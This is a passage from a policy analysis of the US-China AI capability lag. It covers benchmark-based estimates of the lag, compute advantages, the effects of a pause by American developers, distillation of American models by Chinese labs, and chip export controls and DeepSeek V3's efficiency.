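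Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's hacking skills and published the results a week later. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In one, a model had to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and the best earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The best models did this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

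The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models completed it in six and seven.

In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, CFR's Chris McGuire converts these scores into a lag of about six months in hacking. McGuire puts China six to eight months behind overall. The official tests are better evidence than Moonshot's own list, but they cover only one field, and the estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability rests on the browser test alone.

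### Why the figures disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what a lag is. One can look back and ask how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, or look forward and ask when the follower will reach the leader's present level. scaling01 calculated both for Kimi K3, using the Artificial Analysis index and a preliminary estimate of its score on Epoch's index:

| Measure | Gap in months |
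|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, looking back | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Epoch's index, looking back to the nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch's index, looking back along each country's trend | 6.1 |
| Epoch's index, looking forward to the score of Claude Mythos Preview | 8.6 to 11 |

The projections count from 7 April 2026, when Anthropic launched Mythos Preview. If Chinese models stayed on trend, they would match it between late December 2026 and early March 2027. So if American companies had halted when Kimi K3 appeared, Chinese developers would have needed another five to eight months to catch up, assuming they could maintain their pace without new American models.

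The two indexes also measure different skills. Tests of agents and short programming tasks make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, which scaling01 regards as a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general ability. Moonshot's list has a similar emphasis, with 24 of its 35 benchmarks covering images or agents and none covering serious mathematics. Kimi K3 still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems that Epoch uses. Developers can train towards well-known public tests, so a model may look closer to the frontier on those than on private or unfamiliar ones.

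Percentage estimates of the gap are more confusing. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, put China's shortfall at 9% in May and 6% in June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, reports that Bloomberg's figure had fallen to about 3% by October. It also cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the gap at only 2.7% in March, so the two series evidently measure different things.

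A percentage gap in test scores doesn't measure how far behind a follower is in time. On Epoch's index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and the best Chinese model scored less than 6% lower but was at least seven months behind. As the best models approach a test's maximum score, the percentage gap shrinks even if the follower is no closer in time. On a test with a maximum of 100, a model that scores 92 is only about 3% below one that scores 95, but it gets 60% more questions wrong.

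Unreleased models, however, make the true lag longer than release dates suggest. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its launch. scaling01 thinks American companies were also holding back stronger models in July, partly because the law on releasing them was unclear. scaling01 also thinks these companies' more thorough safety testing might hide another month of their lead. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, but probably hold them for less time.

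Even a careful estimate has a large margin of error. The 90% interval for Kimi K3's score on Epoch's index runs from 153.9 to 158.2, a range equal to almost four months of progress at the usual rate.

### Estimates from the autumn

Kimi K3 had fallen from third place to ninth by mid-September, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told China Daily in October that the gap was two to three months. In November, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution put the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Later that month, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) put the lag at up to nine months and blamed it on export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

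The longer estimates look more plausible, because the American record jumped in the autumn. scaling01 had measured Moonshot's progress at 13.8 points a year and Z.ai's at 16.2. At those rates, the two companies would match Claude Fable 5.2's 174 points about 11 to 13 months after its release in November. This leaves out the Chinese models released since July, such as DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, and one strong release could shorten the lag by months.

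### Keeping up and going first

A steady lag does not show how much Chinese developers depend on American developers. Their scores would look the same if they had started later and did their own research just as fast, or if they kept pace by drawing on new American work.

Moonshot's 13.8 points a year was close to OpenAI's 14.3, so Chinese companies can keep pace while someone else is ahead of them. In the delay formula, c is therefore near 1, but r, their speed at the front, is almost unknown.

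The few tests on which a Chinese model came first are more informative, since there was no better model to imitate. scaling01 reports that Kimi K3 beat every other model at building attractive web pages and tied for first with Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. Faster code of this kind also saves time in AI research. In June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 topped a global ranking for programming by agents. Chinese developers can therefore sometimes lead, at least in narrow skills that are easy to test. However, Kimi K3 often calls itself Claude when users ask what model it is, which CFR treats as a sign of distillation, so even its first-place results may depend partly on an American model.

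### Nine times the compute

The main reason to expect a slower frontier under Chinese leadership is that China has much less compute. Parrack estimates that America has about nine times as much, Wang roughly seven times, and Alexander, a year earlier, ten times. Spending plans suggest the gap will not close soon. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing facilities this year. Alibaba, one of China's biggest AI developers, plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

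A ninefold advantage in compute makes American research less than nine times as fast, because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Parrack's figure of 1.9 times compares the research speed of one leading American company with that of one Chinese counterpart, where the American company has about 3.5 times as much compute. The two numbers imply that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute.

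By that rule, an American company could match its Chinese counterpart using 29% of its own research compute. With 57%, it would have twice the counterpart's compute and work 1.4 times as fast, while running at about three quarters of its own full speed. Parrack therefore thinks the United States can pace the frontier. Its real advantage is a lead of several years in compute, and in the meantime it can use the chips it takes away from research to serve customers or work on safety and security.

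The estimate compares companies whose models are equally capable, so it leaves out the advantage of having better AI assistants, as well as differences in staff and ideas. It also depends heavily on the square-root rule, which is uncertain. If speed grew only with the fourth root of compute, the Chinese company would move at 73% of the American pace, and a three-year American halt that began with the Chinese company seven months behind would delay the frontier by about 15 months. If speed were proportional to compute, the Chinese company would move at 29% of the American pace and the delay would be about 28 months.

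Parrack considers three ways the advantage could weaken. One is that China pools its chips in a single project while American companies stay separate. All of China's compute equals about 11% of America's, so a company with a fifth of American compute would still have 1.8 times as much as the Chinese project. But the company's speed advantage would fall from 1.9 to about 1.35, and r would rise from about 0.5 to 0.74. Another is that export controls fail. If that cut the advantage per company to twofold, r would be about 0.7.

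The third danger is that America slows down too much and loses the lead by accident. An American company with more chips could then speed up again and retake the lead, as in the earlier example of the secretive follower. That becomes harder if the new leader already has AI that is much better at research, because it could use that AI to pull further ahead.

### Better algorithms

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a statement, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that seems to weaken the argument from compute. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. Outside estimates of these totals had typically been too high.

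That amount of compute is not far out of China's reach. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Alibaba used about a seventh as much, 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, for Qwen3-Max in 2025. Its equally speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶ operations, but Grok 4 never matched the Claude models of 2026.

Even chips made in China might be enough for one such run. Nvidia's B300 chip can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which a training run might use 40%. At that rate, about 12,000 of them would complete 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026. Training a model like those Claude models might therefore take between a thirteenth and a fifth of that year's output, if Huawei's chips worked together as well as Nvidia's do.

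The difficulty is knowing what to run. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers have to try many ideas to find a better algorithm. According to Epoch AI, AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, even MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), two Chinese companies that can copy much of what others have found. Some ideas also help only at scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saves a larger share of compute in bigger training runs.

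Kaplan's statement therefore implies that China's disadvantage lies in the research before the final training run rather than in the run itself. It also makes the American lead look less secure, because algorithms are easier for a rival to take than data centres. One researcher who changes jobs can bring along an algorithm that took thousands of experiments to find. If American companies halted their research, though, researchers who left them would have no new algorithms to bring.

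### What a Chinese lead would need

A Chinese developer would need far more chips for experiments to set the pace than to catch up, and domestic factories cannot supply them soon. Feith cites an estimate that Huawei's production in 2026 will be only 1% to 2% of America's. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes Huawei can make many more chips, but still finds that its output will fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. China's share of the world's compute is larger than these figures because it also uses foreign chips.

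The obstacle for China is chipmaking machinery as much as chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, has built the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced circuits. AI Futures Project, in *Why America Wins*, expects SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, to still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, which it forecast as the crucial period for AI that improves itself. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, reach a similar conclusion, although they find that Chinese hardware has narrowed the gap in processing power and data transfer. A halt that lasted into the 2030s might give China time to overcome this obstacle, so r could be higher at the end of the halt than at the beginning.

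Staff may be less of a constraint. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Wang adds that Chinese researchers move to America partly for the compute and the colleagues. An American halt would remove some of that attraction, since ambitious researchers have little reason to stay at a company barred from training new models. Some Chinese researchers would probably go home, and research in China would speed up.

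China also has many developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American champions with dozens of strong Chinese companies. If one Chinese company runs out of ideas, another may find a way forward. But dividing scarce chips among dozens of companies leaves each with fewer for large experiments, and pooling the chips would mean backing fewer approaches. Many of these companies are not aiming for the frontier. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes their other priorities to both the limits they face and Chinese government policies.

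AI that speeds up research could widen the gap between leaders and followers. A company with more chips can run more copies of its best model as researchers. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged this advantage noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. During an American halt, a Chinese developer would first have to work with weaker AI than the Americans already had. Once it caught up, it would have equally good AI researchers, but fewer of them. Epoch quotes Tang Jie of Zhipu, who had already suggested that the gap with America "is actually widening".

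### A slowdown by all American companies

These estimates can be used to test a proposal by Larsen and Dean (2026). In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, they propose that AI companies disclose how they use their compute, subject to independent audits, and then move most of it away from research that makes models more capable. Their example company uses 64% of its compute for such research. They estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, by a year. They do not think a year would be enough to make it safe, and would use the time to set up stricter and more lasting rules.

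Under the square-root rule, going from 64% to 15% would slow an American company to about 48% of its normal speed. A Chinese company seven months behind would catch up after about 13 months if it kept its usual pace. With no leader to follow, it would then move at about 53% of the normal American speed, and after two years it would be only two weeks ahead. Almost all of the American company's delay would therefore also delay the global frontier. If China pooled its chips and reached 74%, the Chinese company would lead by nearly three months after two years, but the frontier would still be almost ten months later than it would have been without the cap.

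So a moderate slowdown by all American companies would probably delay the frontier, even without China's cooperation. The risk to the American lead is more serious, especially if the slowdown lasts more than a year. If Chinese developers also slowed down for lack of new American models to copy, America could keep its lead longer than these figures imply.

### Developers in other countries

No developer outside the United States and China is close enough to take over soon. Mistral, a French company, released a model in May 2025 that scored 135 on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic had reached about the same level seven months earlier, and DeepSeek's R1 had scored 139 in January. scaling01 thinks Europe has the money and the talent but has not shown much interest in competing seriously. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the United States had almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing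 clusters in May 2025, with China and all other countries sharing the rest.

Google DeepMind is a partial exception, because Epoch lists its models as both American and British. A law that applied only to work done in the United States might leave its London researchers free to continue, whereas an agreement between companies would cover them. Other countries would matter more if China joined the slowdown. The next developer would then be much further behind but might have years to catch up.

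## What followers take from leaders

Chinese developers have kept pace with American ones on a fraction of the compute, partly by using American work. They read published research, hire people who have worked elsewhere, and train on the outputs of American models. They also learn which ideas work when American companies announce results. How much an American halt would slow them depends on how much of their speed comes from these sources.

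### Research papers and people

The secrets behind an AI model may be only a few sentences long, and they often move between companies and countries "inside the heads of researchers", according to Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Helen Toner runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and is a former OpenAI board member. Ideas can also be stolen, as in 2023, when a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company develops its technology. If American companies stopped publishing, they would close only one of several channels through which ideas spread.

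Knowing a leader's method isn't enough for a follower to catch up. Epoch AI points out that a company that fully understood a new model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leader kept advancing. It would also have to work out which details mattered. For comparison, Epoch cites research on other industries, where a 10% rise in research spending by firms working on similar technology raised a firm's own market value by 2% to 3%. Market value is a rough proxy for research speed, but an effect of that size is far too small to offset a tenfold difference in compute.

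Ideas also flow from China to the United States. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, gave Congress several examples of Chinese inventions that save compute. DeepSeek reduced the compute needed for attention, the step in which a language model works out which earlier words matter for the next one, and Z.ai adopted its method. Moonshot developed a different version of attention that handles inputs of up to a million tokens (pieces of words) with much less memory. Chinese companies often publish their models' weights with detailed technical reports, while most of the best American models are closed. American start-ups build on the Chinese models, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

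If both countries stopped sharing research, American companies might therefore lose access to more published ideas than Chinese companies would. An American halt to AI development would not have that effect, because Chinese companies could keep publishing and American companies could use what they had learned from that research when they restarted.

### Knowing that something works

Developers spend much of their research budgets on ideas that fail. Suppose a developer has ten equally promising ideas, only one of which works. Testing them one at a time will take five or six attempts on average, but only one if another company has already shown which idea works. A company that reveals only that the problem is solvable gives away less, but its rivals then have a reason to continue after nine failures.

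One well-documented case is AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its debut, a small team of academics had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. They knew AlphaFold 2's general design, but not its exact architecture or training method, which DeepMind published the same day RoseTTAFold came out. On a standard measure of how closely a predicted shape matches the real one, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 90.2%. Epoch AI estimates that the academics used about half as much compute as DeepMind.

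Language-model developers moved faster still. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Several other companies had reasoning models within months. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Epoch estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and speculates that o1 took 4 × 10²⁵. Epoch has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1.

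These dates make copying look a little quicker than it was, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. Some of the other teams may already have been working on the same idea, in which case o1 saved them less time. Even so, a lead based on one good idea seems to last months rather than years.

A company can help its rivals without releasing anything. If it announces that an unreleased model has solved a famous problem, its rivals learn that a model can solve it, and any hint about the method narrows their search. To avoid helping them, the company would have to keep its results secret or stop producing them.

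### How distillation works

Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 to make small models out of large ones. A language model gives every possible next word a probability. In the original method, the small model learns to match all of the large model's probabilities, including those for words the large model doesn't choose. A rival that pays for access to a model usually sees only the chosen words, so it learns less from each example. People now call training on those words distillation too, although Epoch regards that as inaccurate.

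*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes four ways a teacher model can help train a student model. The teacher can write new problems and solutions for the student to learn from. It can show its reasoning step by step for the student to imitate. It can remove errors and duplicates from the training data. It can also grade the student's own attempts during reinforcement learning, where good attempts earn a reward, so the student can learn from a good grader without copying its answers.

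DeepSeek showed how well imitation works when it distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models, using about 800,000 examples. The table gives scores, collected by Epoch AI, on two sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME is the harder) and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
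| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are those a model uses for each token. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, so even its largest student is far smaller. The smallest student keeps most of R1's score on MATH, but on GPQA it scores not far above the 25% expected from guessing among the four answers.

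The compute savings from distillation are just as uneven. Epoch finds that without distillation, a model would need several times as much initial training compute to reach the same score on GPQA, and hundreds of times as much or more on MATH. A developer that wants a broadly capable model can't count on savings as large as those on MATH.

Two other cases suggest a smaller saving across many skills. Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold,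 but not tenfold.

Even that may overstate the ability of distilled models, which can do well on popular tests and worse elsewhere. OpenAI's mini models, for instance, are often weaker at recalling facts. Distillation also can't supply everything a reasoning model needs. The student model usually also has to learn by trial and error, in large reinforcement learning runs that its developer must set up and pay for.

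### Accusations and denials

Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence of Chinese companies distilling American models. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get Claude to answer more than 16 million requests. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China and forbids customers to distill it.

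MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic released a newer model. Within 24 hours, MiniMax had moved nearly half of its traffic to that model. It evidently valued access to the latest American capabilities, which it would have lost in an American halt.

In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had held nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total at more than 151 million between May and July. It attributed another 23 million to Moonshot, 12.1 million to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Z.ai and 0.4 million to Xiaomi. The five companies' totals add up to about 190 million, nearly 12 times the February figure.

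Many of those exchanges with Claude may have added little to any model. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and gave the customers Claude's answers. Both also collected exchanges for training, and Moonshot saved at least some of the customer exchanges. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean data it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help build its training systems and research new model designs. This is ordinary work for a good AI assistant, and Alibaba could continue to get such help during a halt as long as it had access to existing models.

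Moonshot denies that Kimi K3 is a copy. Its head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, said in July that the gains came from original architecture (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). Moonshot says its new designs made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into capability. Huang added that a new training method let the company get as much from 20 trillion tokens as it would otherwise have got from 40 trillion. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked Moonshot for giving K3's weights away, conceded that distillation alone could not explain its performance.

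Other researchers said nobody had produced evidence for the American claims about K3, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). Anthropic published its count of exchanges for Moonshot two months later. The count covers May to July, and K3 came out in mid-July, so some of the exchanges came too late to help train it.

Chinese commentators also object to Anthropic's accusation itself. Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called it an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and noted that the whole industry uses distillation (Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate but objects to rivals using it covertly and without permission. When the next capability arrives depends less on whether such use is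 legal than on how much distillation helps.

Moonshot and Anthropic could both be largely right. A better architecture makes the long initial training cheaper, while distillation mostly helps afterwards, when a developer teaches the model to reason, write programs and use tools. K3 could have an original design and still have gotten some of its skills from Claude. Both companies have an interest in the answer, since Moonshot markets K3 as original and Anthropic wants tighter chip controls.

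### How much of China's progress is copied

Anthropic claims that the Chinese companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA went further, issuing a joint advisory that treats distillation as the core of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

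CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, while DeepSeek had used only about 6.4 billion to teach R1 by example. It argues that successful companies in a fiercely competitive market would hardly make this much effort unless it helped them. China also has few firms that sell expert-written training data, so its developers may need American models as a substitute.

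Toner accepts that distillation helps but thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies follow so closely. It lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of training, but the developer has to do the rest itself. Chan also told Congress that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent. He pointed to Chinese companies' research, which American researchers recognize as original, and to their use of smuggled chips and overseas computing power. Both testified in April, before Anthropic reported the larger totals. But those totals show how hard Chinese companies tried to distill models, so they are weak evidence of how much the companies gained.

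Nobody outside the companies can directly measure how much distillation improves their models. According to CNAS, that would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders don't have the data, and the two runs could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores don't show how much of a model's performance comes from distillation either. Chinese models do relatively well at programming and worse at abstract puzzles, perhaps because programming is easier to distil or because Chinese companies care more about skills they can sell. Anthropic reports from its own experiments that distillation can give significant gains with fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it doesn't say how large the gains are.

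By a rough calculation, the larger claims are at least possible. In Parrack's comparison, a leading American company has 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, so the Chinese company would work at about half the American speed. If copying let it do the same work with a third of the compute, its speed would rise to 93% of the American company's under the square-root rule. Chinese companies would therefore need about a several-fold saving to keep pace. The match could be a coincidence, however. Epoch's figures are for training a model, but companies spend most of their compute on experiments, where distillation may save much less.

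### The delay of GLM-5.5

American companies spent 2026 making their models harder to distil, which should have slowed some Chinese developers if they depended on distillation. In November, Reuters reported that Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was running late, partly because of better safeguards against distillation.

This is the best evidence so far that losing access to American outputs slows a follower, but it is only one late model from one company. Developers miss release dates for many reasons, and Z.ai also faced export controls, which the United States extended that month with a new rule on overseas chips. The report suggests that distillation matters to Z.ai but can't show how much of the company's usual speed comes from it.

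Other developers found substitutes when they had trouble distilling a model. According to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot began distilling Google and Meta models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. Earlier in the year, Z.ai tried to extract Claude Fable's hacking skills, gave up when Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model.

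A company that protects only its own models from distillation achieves little, for much the same reason that a pause by one company does. Followers can distil the next-best model instead, and they lose little by doing so when the leaders are nearly level. They would lose much more if every leading company had good safeguards. Even then, if one Chinese company got through, others could distil its model in turn.

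GLM-5.5's delay probably had no effect on the frontier. American companies kept setting records that month, and nobody expected Z.ai to overtake them. The safeguards seem to have lengthened Z.ai's lag behind them.

### Stopping publication, releases or progress

Among brakes on American companies, ending the publication of research slows followers the least. The most advanced companies already keep much of their work private, employees still change jobs, and rivals can still study the finished product. RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy even though its developers had only an outline of AlphaFold 2's design. The frontier might slow a little, because American companies also learn from each other's papers, but it would still advance at nearly full speed.

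A company that **stops releasing models** takes more away from followers. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it had not made available to the general public. If distillation doubles what a follower can do with its compute, losing distillation would cut the follower's speed to about 71% of normal by the square-root rule, and its lag would grow by three and a half months a year. If distillation triples that output, the follower's speed would fall to 58% of normal and its lag would grow by five months a year.

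Those losses would take time to begin, because a follower seven months behind could keep distilling the models already on sale until it had nearly caught up with them. Better safeguards work sooner because they also protect existing models. Neither measure delays the frontier by itself, since the leader can keep building stronger models in private.

Only a leader that stops advancing delays the frontier directly. Its followers would still have its public models and past results, so they could approach the old frontier almost as fast as usual. After that they would have nothing left to copy, and if Parrack is right, they would move at about half the normal American speed. Gan's figure of 13% could be right only if followers depend far more on American work than Toner and Chan believe.

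Safeguards could still make a later halt more effective. Suppose every American company blocked distillation, slowing a Chinese follower to 58% of its usual speed, and then they all halted. A follower seven months behind would need 12 months to catch up instead of seven. A year-long halt would then delay the global frontier by a year, and the American companies would restart at least level with the follower. Without the safeguards, the same halt would delay the frontier by nine and a half months and give the follower the lead.

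## What DeepSeek shows about chip controls

Chip controls are the longest-running brake on AI. The United States imposed them on China in October 2022. Just over two years later, DeepSeek released two models, V3 and R1, that came close to the best American ones. Some observers concluded that the controls had failed, while others concluded that they were working.

### How the rules changed

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers use to train AI. The table shows which of these chips the US Commerce Department has barred from China. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) is the main source.

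| Date | Newly barred | Best Nvidia chips still on sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | A100, H100 | A800, H800 |
| October 2023 | A800, H800 | H20 |
| Spring 2025 | H20 | Weaker chips only |
| Summer 2025 | None | H20, under licence |
| January 2026 | None | H200, under licence, case by case |

Nvidia used a gap in the 2022 rule by slowing the links through which its chips exchange data to 400 gigabytes a second and selling the slower versions to China as the A800 and H800. A year later the department closed this gap by also limiting a chip's total processing performance. Nvidia then offered the H20, which calculates much more slowly but has fast memory, so it is better suited to inference (running a finished model for users) than to training. In December 2024 the department also restricted the fast memory that AI chips need and more chipmaking machines, which affected Chinese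 chipmakers as well as their customers.

The second Trump administration tightened the controls and then loosened them. It stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 to China in the spring of 2025, then allowed sales again that summer in return for 15% of the proceeds. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 as well. The government takes 25% through an import tariff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) estimates that the H20 had about a sixth of the H200's power.

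The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the conditions for these sales. China may receive at most half as many of a given chip as American customers have received, the sales may not delay any American order, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. The more advanced Blackwell chips remain off limits. Since 19 November 2026, companies have also needed a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres abroad that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

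Few H200s have reached China. By July the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese buyers, but Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, called the number of chips shipped "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

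Beijing was also holding back purchases. It encouraged companies to boycott American chips "unless absolutely necessary" (quoted in CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*). In August it let in the first H200s, for ByteDance and Tencent. Each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). China's own government has therefore caused part of the country's chip shortage since 2025, which makes the effect of the American controls harder to measure.

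### The $5.6 million model

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, the chip Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rule. The whole run took 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour), or about eight weeks on the cluster, according to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the run would cost $5.576 million.

This figure covers only V3's final training run, though many people took it as the full cost of building such a model. DeepSeek states that it excludes earlier research and smaller experiments on designs and data. It also leaves out salaries and the price of the chips. According to press reports, DeepSeek owned about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), put their cost at around $1 billion. If all of them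 had been H800s, V3's final run would have occupied them for a little over two days.

The figure for the training run itself is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to estimate that a model of V3's size should need about 2.5 million GPU-hours. OpenAI used a similar amount, 2.1 million hours on H100s, to train gpt-oss, a smaller and later open-weight model, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). V3 looked so cheap partly because people compared it with Meta's Llama 3.1, which took 30.84 million hours on H100s and performed no better, as *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out.

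### How V3 saved compute

The largest saving came from mixture-of-experts layers. In an ordinary language model, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so it can store a lot of knowledge while doing far less arithmetic. Llama 3.1 uses all of its 405 billion parameters for each token, about 11 times as many as V3 uses, and its training took about 11 times as many GPU-hours. The two models trained on similar amounts of text, so this design choice could account for most of the difference in GPU-hours.

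Mixture-of-experts models are difficult to train because the router may send most tokens to a few experts while the chips that hold the others sit idle. To prevent this, DeepSeek checked each expert's load after every training step and made the router slightly less likely to choose the overloaded experts and slightly more likely to choose the others.

V3 also has a **compressed attention memory**. A language model stores a set of numbers for each earlier token to avoid recalculating them, and in a long conversation these can fill a chip's memory. V3 stores a much shorter set for each token and reconstructs the rest when needed. This mostly makes the model cheaper to run, but it also helps with reinforcement learning, because the model has to write huge numbers of practice answers.

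The third saving was **low-precision arithmetic**. Developers usually train models with numbers that take 16 bits of memory or more. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of the work, which need half the memory of 16-bit numbers and which Hopper chips can multiply about twice as fast. Rounding errors can ruin a training run, so the company kept the more sensitive steps at higher precision. DeepSeek says nobody had previously shown that this works for such a large model.

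DeepSeek also worked around the H800's weakness, the slow links between chips. It scheduled the work so that chips exchanged data while they were calculating and rarely had to wait. Because the 2022 rule had left the H800's computing power almost intact, it then did little to hold DeepSeek back.

DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further with reinforcement learning. A common rule of thumb for training compute is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3's 14.8 trillion tokens. That is most of the 4 × 10²⁴ that Epoch AI estimates for R1. Epoch's estimate for o1 is ten times as high, but it is too speculative to show how much more efficient DeepSeek was than OpenAI.

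### Two readings of V3 and R1

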